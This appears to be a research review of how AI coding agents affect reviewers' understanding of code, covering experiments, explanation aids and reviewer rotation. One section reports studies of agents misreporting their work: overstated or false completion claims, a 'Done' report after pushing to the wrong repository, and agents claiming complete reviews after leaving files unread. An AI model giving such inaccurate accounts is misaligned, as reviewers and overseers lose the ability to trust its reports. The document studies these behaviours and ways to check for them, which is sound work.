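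Participants who relied more on the chat were slower to find errors. The researchers measured how many lines of the final program came from the AI's answers and how much of the task description participants had copied into their prompts. Each was associated with slower error-finding, and the two together were associated with a larger slowdown than their separate effects would suggest. The analysis was unplanned, and participants chose how much to rely on the AI, so those who copied the most may have been less interested in the task from the start.

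General programming skill mattered at least as much as having written the code. Programmers spent 37% less time per error for each extra point on a five-point self-rating of programming ability, and 22% less when they had written the code instead of generating it. A skilled programmer may therefore review agent-written code well even after losing some familiarity with it, at least when the errors are visible in the code itself.

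### Why the experiments disagree

Other experiments found anything from a large loss of understanding to no detectable loss. Their results are hard to combine because they test different kinds of knowledge and compare AI with different alternatives. *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) is the smallest study after that of Qiao and colleagues. According to Oertel and colleagues' summary, it found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI.

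| Study | People | What the researchers compared | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oertel and colleagues | 35 | Own code and code from an AI chat | 88.5% and 80% of errors found |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Learning a programming library without and with AI | 67% and 50% on a quiz |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 | A chatbot that gives only snippets and an agent that edits code | Much lower with the agent |
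| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | Work in an unfamiliar codebase without and with Copilot | 52% and 48% on a quiz, no clear difference |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | Work without and with AI | No major difference |

The two studies without a clear overall loss are the two smallest, so they could easily have missed a loss as large as the one Oertel and colleagues found. The larger studies don't settle whether reviewers lose familiarity with code, and Shen and Tamkin's is about familiarity with a tool rather than a project. Their quiz averages, which differ by 17 percentage points, come from Anthropic. The paper also gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points.

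Balepur and colleagues come closest to testing work with an agent, although no group in their study worked entirely without AI. The agent's users did worse on three of the four kinds of question about their own code, but not on questions about how the website would behave if someone changed a particular snippet. This is slightly encouraging, because reviewers spend much of their time predicting the effects of changes. In the study by Qiao and colleagues, scores on similar questions fell from 57% to 50% with Copilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

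The students in Balepur and colleagues' study also had to add features to their websites without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did about as well as the others, because they started with better code. Once the researchers accounted for this difference in starting code, students who understood their code less tended to do worse. A team could go a long time without noticing that it understands less of its code, because good code makes the next change easier.

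With the agent, even weaker programmers submitted accurate work, but they understood it less well than stronger programmers understood theirs. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the quality of a pull request whether the person who submitted it could explain it.

### The way people use AI

Among participants who had AI, quiz scores varied widely with how they used it. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of these participants and sorted them into six groups by how they had used the AI. The groups that had the AI do all the coding, gradually came to rely on it, or asked it to fix every error averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. The groups that asked for explanations or asked only about concepts averaged between 65% and 86%.

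The two people who had the AI write the code and then asked questions about it had the highest average. Before asking questions, they had worked in nearly the same way as the four who simply pasted in the answer and averaged 39%. The two took about four and a half minutes longer. The percentages are very rough because the groups are so small, but they make it doubtful that people must type code themselves to understand it.

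Qiao and colleagues found a similar split. After writing code with Copilot, participants with higher comprehension went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as those with lower comprehension. They spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's responses, while the lower-comprehension group spent 24%. According to Oertel and colleagues, Alakmeh and colleagues identified a group of "AI-steered" developers who performed well only while they had AI and struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned elsewhere.

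Reviewing habits seem to matter too. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time scored 78% on the questions, while those who let edits through automatically scored 62%. But the first group had also done better on a test of background knowledge (71% against 60%), and their 78% was still below the average for students who had only the snippets.

A weakness of all these comparisons is that the participants chose how to use the AI. People who already understand more may ask better questions, so copying their habits might not give someone else their scores. An older memory experiment offers some evidence that attention itself matters. Grinschgl and colleagues found that people who relied on an external aid did better at the task in hand but remembered less on a surprise test. The loss almost disappeared among people who knew about the test in advance,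 even when they had to use the aid. A maintainer who expects to be called when refunds fail may therefore learn more from reading the same pull request than one who expects the agent to fix everything.

### Do people still read agents' changes?

Maintainers can renew their knowledge of the code through review only if they read the changes. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests in a sample of public repositories had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones. If the trend is typical, people at first often merged agents' work without checking it, then began to treat it more like a colleague's.

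The reviews may still be less thorough. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' changes and commented less over time. More pull requests can get a review while each reviewer looks less closely.

Comparisons of review also depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as independent, and less if not. Independence matters less for keeping knowledge in the team, because a developer who carefully reads her own agent's work learns from it. But if nobody else reads it, the team loses that knowledge if she leaves.

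Approval records can also be misleading. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a financial technology startup where Manji leads a team of three engineers. The team merged 786 pull requests, and agents were involved in at least 657 of them. From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main codebase, excluding automatic updates, had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account.

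Manji sometimes made the decision and had an agent pass it on, and sometimes let the agent decide, but kept no record of which. A researcher who counted approvals would record all 71 as reviewed by a person. For the same reason, the true share of unread changes in public repositories could be higher than 14%, though nothing suggests that most teams work this way.

The startup's two other engineers gave 3 and 4 out of 5 to the statement that they had read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests. The one who gave it a 3 explained that review agents read the changes and drafted the review, while the engineer checked their findings and decided whether to approve. The work had shifted from reading code towards making decisions. A reviewer who works this way may catch many errors without coming to understand the code well.

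Both engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values, and that reading the changed lines alone added little. If they are right, a team has a good reason to read less. But the value of reading may only show months later, when somebody has to review a change that depends on that code.

Volume also makes reading harder. In the last few weeks of Manji's study, which included a backlog, the team merged about 129 pull requests a week. Reading each one for 20 minutes would take one person 43 hours a week.

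### What teams report after months

Practitioners describe consequences that no experiment has tested. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources, 58 of them articles by practitioners and 11 from companies or vendors. The writers report that debugging takes more effort, that knowledge becomes concentrated in a few people and that newcomers take longer to settle in because their colleagues can't explain the code. One says that a ten-minute fix can become "a four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody understands the system.

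The review set out to describe what practitioners say and gives no frequencies, so it can't show how common these problems are. Tavantzis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", which would mostly find people who believe they have seen the problem. Many of the articles respond to a blog post by Storey, who also co-authored the review, so the 76 reports aren't all independent observations. They are still useful for deciding what to measure.

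Students' accounts are similar. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) summarises Ahmad's analysis of 621 diaries from 207 students working on software projects with AI. Some students accepted code as a black box or skipped checking it, while others used AI to help them understand the project. The paper adds that the amount of AI use is a poor measure of the problem. A team building software for a shop could generate most of the screens with AI and lose little that matters, but it would be in serious trouble if nobody understood the component that sends money to the bank.

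Practitioners whose accounts Agarwal and colleagues analysed also describe a vicious circle in which hurried reviews weaken people's understanding of the system, which makes their next reviews worse. Tavantzis and colleagues similarly suggest that developers who no longer understand their systems may come to depend on AI for decisions they can't evaluate. Each step is plausible, but both groups of researchers present the loop as a hypothesis for others to test.

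Some developers have stopped trying to keep up with the code that agents write. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes teams that knowingly accept working code before they understand it. One developer reported asking the AI to analyse and fix bugs that people can't understand, and then running the tests.

Letting people lose familiarity with code could be a reasonable choice. Cognitive debt is the gap between what a team understands and what its work requires it to understand, so the debt shrinks if agents take over some of that work. If an agent can reliably repair a shop's refund code, the shop may not need a person who can. But whoever approves the repair still has to know what the shop wants. If the agent misunderstood a tax rule and wrote both the code and the tests, the tests would not reveal the mistake. Delegating repairs therefore reduces the need to know the code's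 details more than the need to know its purpose.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Claude translated about 535,000 lines in 11 days, under the supervision of one engineer. Reading that much code at 500 lines an hour would take 27 working weeks, so most of what the engineer knew about the new code afterwards can't have come from reading it line by line.

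A port is nevertheless a favourable case, because it is meant to keep the program's behaviour the same. A supervisor who knew the Zig version would still know what each part is for, why the designers chose it and which unusual cases had caused trouble, which is much of what Naur calls the program's theory. They would be less likely to know how the Rust code manages memory, or where the agents had to depart from the original because the two languages work differently. An engineer who had never worked on the Zig version would have neither kind of knowledge.

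If agents had instead written half a million lines of new software in 11 days, there would have been no earlier version for the supervisor to be familiar with. The supervisor would have had only the instructions, the test results and whatever parts of the code they had time to read.

Researchers could measure what a supervisor retains by adapting Oertel and colleagues' method. They could plant errors in the translated code and time three people looking for them: the supervisor, a maintainer who had worked only on the old version, and a skilled outsider. Some errors should violate a past design decision rather than break a single line. If the supervisor did no better than the other maintainer, supervising the port would have added little to what they already knew from the old code. Repeating the test after six months of further changes by agents would show how long knowledge of the old code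 stays useful.

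## Can documents and AI explanations stand in for familiarity?

A reviewer who has never worked on a project, or has forgotten how it works, can now ask an AI about it. A model can read in seconds what a person would need a day to read. AI already seems to shorten the earliest stage of onboarding. For example, it could have immediately told METR's contractors what an unfamiliar tool such as DVC was for.

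Many reviewers already use AI to understand code changes. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company and interviewed 24 more. Of the respondents who described how they use AI for review, 79% use it to understand pull requests. Interviewees used it this way more often when the code was unfamiliar or the change was large. Most respondents also thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%).

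Even so, the people who used AI for review were slightly more likely to find it hard to keep up with the volume of pull requests, perhaps because heavy workloads push people towards AI. The survey therefore can't show whether AI shortens the time it takes to learn the context of one change.

The time saved also depends on how much the reviewer trusts the explanation. Suppose an AI explanation cuts an outsider's context acquisition for the partial refunds from 80 minutes to 20, but she then spends 30 minutes checking it. The checking is context acquisition too, so she saves 30 minutes rather than 60. If she doesn't check, she saves the full hour but may misunderstand the refund code.

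### Which gaps each aid can fill

The online shop's reviewer lacks several kinds of knowledge, and no single aid supplies them all.

| Aid | What she could learn from it | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request description | The shop wants partial refunds for damaged goods | The tax rule, if nobody told the agent |
| Recorded design reasons | The code waits for the bank because customers were once paid twice | Any decision that nobody recorded |
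| Context file written for agents | The shop stores money in whole cents | Exceptions to the rule |
| Map of the code | Which functions call the refund code | The nightly program, which shares only a database table with it |
| AI that answers questions | A function for dividing amounts already exists | Anything she doesn't think to ask about |

The description takes the least effort for the reviewer to get, because the agent writes it anyway. Descriptions may be improving. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents said descriptions lack needed context less often than before AI-assisted coding, and 20% said more often. But 49% said authors are now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often. A reviewer may therefore get a fuller description from an author who can't explain the change any further.

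A well-organised description might also save time. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents and found that those with more structured descriptions tended to get faster responses and be completed sooner. This is weak evidence that structure helps reviewers read faster, because the association rests largely on OpenAI's Codex, the only one of the five that often used headings and lists. Half of Codex's completed pull requests were merged or closed within 0.02 hours, or about 72 seconds, which is too short for anyone to learn a project's context.

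The other agents don't fit the pattern well either. Cursor wrote mostly plain text and had the second-shortest median time, 54 minutes, compared with 13 hours for GitHub Copilot. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could explain the association.

### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Storey uses the term "intent debt" for the absence or erosion of a system's recorded goals, constraints and reasons. It is a gap in the documents people could consult, whereas cognitive debt is a gap in what they understand. If the shop's maintainers have forgotten why the refund code waits for the bank, they can check the incident report, but if nobody wrote one, they may have no way to find out.

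An AI can't reliably recover the reason from the code, because people can write the same code for different reasons. The wait might be there to prevent double payments, to avoid a bank's charge for repeated requests, or because somebody copied it from an example. A model that has read every file can suggest all three but has no evidence for choosing between them. The tax rule is even harder to recover, because the shop has never made partial refunds and nothing in its code indicates how to handle tax on them.

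Old discussions and the revision history may contain the answer, so an AI with access to them has a better chance of finding it than one that sees only the current files. Storey advises recording intent when people make the decision, because it can be impossible to recover later. People can still tidy messy code later.

A team can write a decision record, a short document that explains what the team chose, why, and what it rejected. It can also write tests that capture what the code is meant to do, such as one that simulates a slow bank and fails if a customer is paid twice.

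Reviewers seem to want to know the author's reasons for a change. Newman and colleagues asked respondents which strategies they had used or seen, and which two had helped most. Among those who had used or seen reviewers being given more context on the author's intent, about 70% put it in their top two. The figure was about 65% for expecting authors to review their own work first, and under half for documenting implicit knowledge about the codebase. These are opinions, but they suggest that reasons for a particular change help a reviewer more than general documentation does.

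Much of the general documentation is now written as instructions for AI. In the same survey, 55% of respondents had put a repository's or team's expectations into reusable instructions for AI review, or had seen others do it. A human outsider can read these too. But one developer complained that agents try to follow past decisions "that were never intended to be that strict." This mistake is more likely when a rule is written without its reason. For example, "Store amounts in whole cents" is good advice for refunds, but an agent that applied it to exchange rates would ruin them.

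Storey warns that having AI write the missing documents can give a team the appearance of understanding and make cognitive debt harder to detect. The AI could also write down a guess, such as that the wait avoids bank charges. The next reviewer would then have a document to cite and less reason to ask anyone.

### Maps of the code

Software can map some of the structure of a change directly from the code. *CG-Diff* groups the changed functions in a pull request by which ones call each other, instead of listing them file by file. In 15 pull requests that one of its researchers inspected, 58 of the 110 called functions that a reviewer needed to read were in a different file from the code that called them. The tool helped the seven developers who tried it orient themselves before they read the code in depth.

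The map covers only the changed code, though, and the researchers chose test cases with few references to anything outside the pull request. It should help a reviewer navigate the shop's 30 edited files, but it won't show the nightly program, which isn't one of them.

An AI-drawn map can cover the whole project. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a model divides a project into at most about eight parts by function, draws labelled arrows between them, and updates the map as the agent works. For the shop, the model might connect refunds to the nightly accounts because both use the same table. It might also miss that connection, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the map that an arrow was missing.

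In the experiment, 16 developers used an agent to make three successive changes to an existing program. Eight had the map and a chat window, and the other eight had only the chat window. Afterwards, they all answered questions about the code.

| Median result | Map and chat | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Features they had the agent build (16 points) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| A feature they had not changed (5 points) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
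| How parts relate, across all questions (18 points) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Exact locations, across all questions (5 points) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra time on later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 min | 4.5 min |

Only the difference in pace is reasonably clear. With eight people in each group, the differences in scores could easily be due to chance. If they are real, using the map helps people understand how a system fits together but leaves them less able to find the code. A reviewer needs to understand the system to suspect a problem with the accounts, and needs to find the code to confirm it.

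The chat-only group slowed down on the later tasks, while the group with the map kept its pace. Chou and colleagues suggest that the map helped people carry understanding from one task to the next, as a substitute for familiarity should. But both groups scored badly on features they had requested within the past hour, and all eight people with the map admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. The experiment also didn't measure whether the map helped anyone catch an error.

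### Explanations on request

In design workshops for *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), 17 practitioners proposed reviewing an agent's work at three levels. The reviewer starts with diagrams and a guided explanation of the whole change, then looks at the risk in each file, and finally reads small groups of related edits.

In a later survey of 43 practitioners who had watched an animated demonstration of the tool but had not used it, 63% expected it to reduce their review effort. They rated the overview, which would supply most of the context, lowest of the three levels (3.50 out of 5, against 3.91 for the small groups of edits). This may be partly because the tool is designed mainly for people who directed the agent themselves and already know the codebase.

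The tool could still help an outsider a good deal, because it treats a change as riskier if it affects lines that have rarely changed. Nobody has changed the shop's bank wait in two years, so the tool could flag its removal. The flag wouldn't explain why the wait matters, but it would prompt the outsider to ask about it, which they would otherwise have no reason to do.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the company WirelessCar that compared two versions of an AI code review assistant. One presented a review at the start, and the other answered questions on request. Both searched for relevant context outside the code change. Developers generally preferred the version that started with a review, but their preference depended on how well they knew the codebase and how serious the pull request was.

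People's preferences are a poor guide to whether an explanation makes them more accurate. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 people saw AI reviews with three levels of explanation and decided whether to accept a code change. More explanation raised their trust in the AI. The experiment didn't vary whether the AI was right, so we can't tell whether the extra trust was deserved.

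The researchers suggest a larger trial that gives people both correct and flawed recommendations at each level of explanation. If the trial also timed reviewers and included both maintainers and outsiders, it could show whether explanations save outsiders time without making them miss more errors.

### When the agent explains its own work

The main objection to relying on explanations is that they often come from the agent under review. If the agent misunderstood the tax rule, its summary and its tests will probably repeat the mistake, so an outsider who compares the two will find that they agree. The summary also can't mention the nightly program, because the agent never found it.

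Agents also misreport what they did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also examined a separate set of 339 such claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected. Of these, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent's work passed 225 tests and the agent reported "Done", but it had pushed the work to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed.

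Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, finding a clear mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests by agents. Their program missed almost half of the mismatches in a validation sample and raised some false alarms, but a rough correction for both errors raises the figure only to about 2.4%.

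The two studies differ mainly in what they count. Gong and colleagues' program compares a description's length, the file types it mentions and the kind of task with the actual change. Yang and colleagues checked individual claims. A description can list the right files and still wrongly claim that the fix works, so Yang and colleagues' higher figure is more relevant to a reviewer who wants to rely on the description.

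Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models sets of files to review, each set small enough for the model to take in at once. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent read none of the distinctive lines in at least one file. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 28% it didn't disclose the gap.

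Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. The unread files probably explain most of this difference, but the false claim also removes the human reviewer's reason to check those files herself. The models tested included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which newer versions have since replaced, so the exact rates may have changed.

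### Ways to check an explanation

A company can ask a separate model to check the agent's account. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the records of the work, guided by the kinds of false claim they had found earlier. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When they only asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. The checker's instructions therefore make a large difference, and using a separate model isn't enough on its own.

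Even a perfect checker of claims would miss what a report leaves out. It would also struggle with the shop's tax rule, because the records would show that the agent wrote tax code and that its tests passed, but not what the finance department wanted. A second model without the same document may well make the same guess. It can also skip files, as Smyth and colleagues' results show. Heander and colleagues recommend using an AI judge to direct a reviewer's attention, not to make the decision.

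Explanations can also link each claim to evidence. Yang and colleagues propose that a report should state which version of the code a claim concerns, under what conditions the agent checked it, and what the agent hasn't checked. One agent reported "All clean" on the basis of a log line that read "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." If that line had appeared beside the claim, a reviewer could have seen that the log showed only that the check had run. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how such links affect reviewers' decisions.

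Links still point the reviewer to what the agent did, but the greater danger may be in what it never looked at. Smyth and colleagues used the agents' logs to identify unread files, without asking an AI to judge. A review tool could do the same, then search those files for mentions of the refunds table. That search would probably find the nightly program, even if the outsider didn't know it existed.

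The technical evidence doesn't show who can answer a question about purpose. Rahman and colleagues found that practitioners value clear statements of who owns an AI-written change. For the partial refunds, naming someone who knows what finance agreed could help the reviewer more than another page of explanation.

Spot checks take the least effort. Gong and colleagues suggest checking that the change isn't empty, that the description isn't too short for the amount of code, and that no template text such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) is left in it. These checks catch unfinished work but not false claims that are stated confidently.

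To catch one of those, the reviewer has to test individual claims. The reports in Yang and colleagues' evaluation contained about six checkable claims each. If one of the six is false and she tests two at random, she has a one in three chance of finding it. She can improve those odds by starting with the claims that would do the most harm if false, but she needs to know the project to recognise them. A maintainer who remembers the double payments would first check the sentence about retries, while an outsider might check that the tests had passed.

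## Should one reviewer stay with a project, or should reviewers rotate?

A maintainer who remembers the double payments knows which of an agent's claims to check first, and no summary fully replaces that memory. The shop could therefore send her every pull request that touches refunds, or it could rotate them among reviewers so that several people learn the code and nobody gets too used to the agent. Keeping one reviewer saves hours under almost any assumptions. The effect on accuracy is less certain, although evidence from US audits suggests that replacing one senior person every few years does little harm, while replacing several at once does some harm.

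### How much time a dedicated reviewer saves

Suppose a reviewer needs A hours to get to know a project, u hours before each later review to catch up on what has changed, and E hours to examine the work in each review. A dedicated reviewer who does all n reviews gets to know the project only once, so she spends A + (n − 1)u + nE hours. If a new person does each review, each of them must get to know the project, and the total is n(A + E) hours.

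Suppose learning the project (A) takes 6 hours, catching up before each later review (u) takes half an hour, and examining a change (E) takes 2 hours. Over ten reviews, a dedicated reviewer spends 6 + 4.5 + 20 = 30.5 hours, while ten newcomers spend 80 hours in total. Context takes up 34% of the dedicated reviewer's time and 75% of the newcomers'. The newcomers' share is over half only because A is larger than E in this example.

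Two people could also take turns. Both have to learn the project, and each has two changes to catch up on before a review instead of one, so the catch-up time u rises to about an hour. Ten reviews then take 12 hours of learning the project, 8 of catching up and 20 of reviewing, for a total of 40 hours.

Subtracting the first formula from the second gives the dedicated reviewer's saving, (n − 1)(A − u). The examination time cancels out, so the saving depends only on the number of reviews and on how much quicker it is to catch up than to start from nothing. The saving disappears as u approaches A, which can happen if an agent rewrites much of the project between reviews.

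The table shows how quickly the saving shrinks if the agent makes a fixed fraction of a reviewer's knowledge out of date between reviews, and relearning it takes the same fraction of the six hours.

| Knowledge out of date by the next review | One dedicated reviewer | Two alternating reviewers | A new reviewer each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 30.5 hours | about 40 hours | 80 hours |
| 25% | 39.5 hours | 53 hours | 80 hours |
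| 50% | 53 hours | 68 hours | 80 hours |
| 100% | 80 hours | 80 hours | 80 hours |

The dedicated reviewer saves a third of the hours even if half of what she knows goes out of date each time. The bottom row is also unlikely. An agent can replace all of the shop's refund code in a week, but the tax rule and the bank's slow days will stay the same.

These totals assume that newcomers learn the project. If each of the ten spends one hour on context instead of six, they need 30 hours altogether, about the same as the dedicated reviewer. A manager comparing timesheets would conclude that rotation takes no extra time, and would see only later that the reviewers had missed errors.

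### What the hours leave out

A dedicated reviewer will probably come to trust an agent as she sees more of its work. Yu and colleagues, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that reviewers approved more of agents' changes and commented less over time. Some of that trust is justified, because she has learned which mistakes the agent tends to make. But a good record proves less than it seems to. An agent that makes a harmful mistake in 6% of its changes still has about a one in twenty chance of getting through fifty in a row without one. The record also includes only the mistakes she recognised, and it applies only to the model that did the work. If the shop switches to a newer model, she may go on trusting the agent because of the old model's record.

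Growing trust lowers E in the formula, so it looks like efficiency. Auditing researchers have faced the same ambiguity. Gipper and colleagues describe a study by Bedard and Johnstone in which audit teams planned more hours when a new partner took over. Bedard and Johnstone cautioned that, without a measure of quality, they couldn't tell whether the later drop in hours came from partners getting to know the client or becoming less sceptical.

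A reviewer who stays with a project can also keep a mistaken belief about it. If the shop's reviewer wrongly believes that the company retired the nightly program last year, she will approve every change that breaks it, and ten of her reviews will protect against that error no better than one.

The reviewer may also leave. If she goes after five reviews, her successor has to learn the project anew, which raises the total from 30.5 hours to 36. Keeping a second reviewer throughout adds 9.5 hours whether or not anyone leaves, which is more than the 5.5 hours lost if she does. The reason to keep a second reviewer is therefore to preserve knowledge a successor couldn't recover, such as why the refund code waits for the bank if nobody wrote the reason down.

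Rotating reviewers should help most with mistakes that have been in the code for a long time, and do the most harm with new ones. Suppose the shop has been refunding the wrong amount of tax for a year, and any outsider who reviews a change has a 10% chance of noticing. If ten outsiders take turns, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them notices, while a dedicated reviewer who overlooked the problem at the start may never see it. But if a new change will pay customers twice as soon as it goes live, only the person reviewing that change can stop it, so that person should be whoever knows refunds best.

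### What happens when audit partners rotate

US audits offer a large natural test of rotation. The partner who leads a public company's audit must hand it over after five consecutive years and stay off it for another five. After Enron collapsed, regulators shortened the limit from seven years to five. They wanted to stop partners getting too close to their clients and to bring in someone who had not approved the earlier work.

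The regulator's records that Gipper and colleagues studied also cover 3,852 changes of lead partner within the same audit firm. CPA Practice Advisor, an accounting news site, reports that 2,385 of these were mandatory. The researchers compared each year of a partner's term with the third year, allowing for lasting differences between clients and for changes in each client's size, finances and risk.

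| Year of the partner's term | All audit hours | Lead partner's hours | Fee for the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.3% | +3.3% | −1.4% |
| 2 | +1.0% | +1.6%* | −0.4%* |
| 4 | −0.5%* | −4.4% | +0.8% |
| 5 | +0.4%* | −15.4% | +0.7%* |

*Not statistically significant.

The median audit took 6,530 hours, so a new partner adds roughly 150 hours in the first year, only about ten of which are the partner's own. This is a small increase compared with changing the whole audit firm, which added about 10% in the first year in the same data. More recently promoted partners needed about 5% more of their own time at the start, while experienced partners showed no clear increase, so general skill seems to have made up for some of the missing familiarity with the client.

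The audit firm bears the cost at first, because it works longer for a lower fee. It then raises the fee over the rest of the term, so the client eventually pays at least some of that cost. The first-year discount was clear only in cities where audit firms compete strongly, which suggests that clients use the change of partner as a chance to bargain.

The researchers found almost no relation between a partner's time with a client and the quality of the audit. They looked at unusual accounting figures, later corrections to the accounts, warnings about weak controls, and inspections by both the regulator and the audit firms. The one exception was that companies announced corrections to earlier accounts slightly more often soon after a new partner took over. The rate fell by about half a percentage point with each year of the partner's term, compared with an average rate of 6%. This would happen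 if new partners found errors that their predecessors missed.

The evidence against other effects is stronger for some measures than for others. With nearly 17,000 yearly observations, the researchers could have detected even a tiny drift in the accounting figures. But the most direct measure of audit quality is the regulator's inspections, which covered only 1,560 of the audits and found deficiencies in 34% of them. The estimate is compatible with that rate falling by as much as about 4 percentage points between a partner's first and fifth years, or rising by as much as about 9. Major problems found in the firms' own inspections became more common by 0.8 percentage points a year, though this could be due to chance.

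Gipper and colleagues' interpretation is that quality may have held up after rotations because audit teams put in the extra hours. This fits the earlier evidence that new auditors do worse when they start late in the year. A company that rotates its code reviewers without giving them time to learn shouldn't expect the same result.

Replacing several people at once had clearer effects. Some new lead partners arrived together with a new senior manager or a new review partner, a second partner who checks the audit. In such a team's first year, companies were about two percentage points more likely to announce corrections to earlier accounts and about two points more likely to publish accounts that later needed correcting. The new teams apparently found more old errors but also missed more new ones.

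All of these results are associations, since audit firms choose which partner goes to which client, and 38% of the partners left before their five years were up. Partners were more likely to leave early without an obvious reason like retirement or promotion when an audit had gone wrong. Replacing the lead partner is also a mild form of rotation, because the lead partner works less than 5% of the hours and most of the team stays. The nearest equivalent at the shop would be to replace the technical lead and keep the reviewers. Because the law stops everyone at five years, the data can't show how well a partner would audit in year ten.

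### Seven years at a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has allowed longer terms for its resident inspectors, who work at the site they inspect and are much closer to dedicated reviewers. NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) requires resident inspectors at certain nuclear fuel facilities to observe the operator's work directly, keep up with the plant's current state and do most of the initial inspection after an incident.

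A policy from NRC (2005) limited resident inspectors at power reactors to seven years at one site but did not limit how many sites they could work at in a career. When an inspector moved, the NRC therefore lost the benefit of their familiarity with that plant but kept their skill. The limit is meant to protect inspectors' objectivity, which NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* treats as something managers must actively supervise.

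NRC (2019) applied the same limit to fuel facilities and provided for a turnover period with an additional inspector on site. It told managers to make sure that the extra person didn't by itself increase the hours spent on routine inspections, evidently to limit the burden of the overlap. These policies show how one regulator balanced familiarity against independence, but they aren't studies and don't show whether inspections got better or worse when the inspector changed.

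### Choosing reviewers so that knowledge spreads

Research on software has focused mainly on the opposite risk, that too few people know the code. The proposed remedy is to choose reviewers partly for what they would learn. Mirsaeedi and Rigby (2020), in *Mitigating Turnover with Code Review Recommendation*, measured this risk by counting files that at most one active developer knows. They used the histories of real projects to simulate different rules for assigning reviewers.

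Sending each change to the people who own its files is the natural way to get a familiar reviewer, but it increased the number of files at risk by up to 65%. Favouring people who would learn something and were likely to stay reduced the number by 29%, but it also made reviews much less expert. Mirsaeedi and Rigby's tool, Sofia, suggests an expert unless the change includes a file at risk, in which case it suggests someone who could learn the file.

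*The Cost vs the Benefit of Adding an Extra Code Reviewer* instead simulated keeping the usual reviewer and adding a second one where knowledge is scarce.

| Rule | Reviewers' expertise | Pull requests with an extra reviewer | Files at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign file owners | – | none | up to 65% more |
| Assign people who will learn and stay | 26% lower | none | 29% fewer |
| Sofia | 6% higher | none | 28% fewer |
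| Add a reviewer in selected cases | – | 1.9% | 42% fewer |
| Add a reviewer whenever knowledge is at risk | – | 16.6% | 82% fewer |

The last two rows show sharply diminishing returns. After the first 42 percentage points of protection, the next 40 take nearly eight times as many extra reviews. If every extra reviewer at the shop needed six hours to learn the project and two to examine the change, the selective rule would add about 15 hours per hundred pull requests and the broad one about 133. A dedicated reviewer would spend about 256 hours on the same hundred, so the selective rule would increase total reviewing time by 6% and the broad one by about half.

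Spreading knowledge works only if the people who receive it stay and have time to review. Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023) point out in *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* that measures against turnover tend to add to developers' workloads, so they propose choosing reviewers to spread knowledge while sharing the work more evenly.

The percentages in these simulations are much more precise than the idea of knowledge behind them, which assumes that reviewers learn a file by being assigned a change to it. Real reviewers sometimes approve a change after a glance, and may then know no more about the file than before. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2021), a Never Work in Theory discussion of earlier research by Rigby and others, also doubts that changes to files capture who knows what, but offers no better measure. Agents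 make the problem worse, since a person can now submit a change to a file without having read it.

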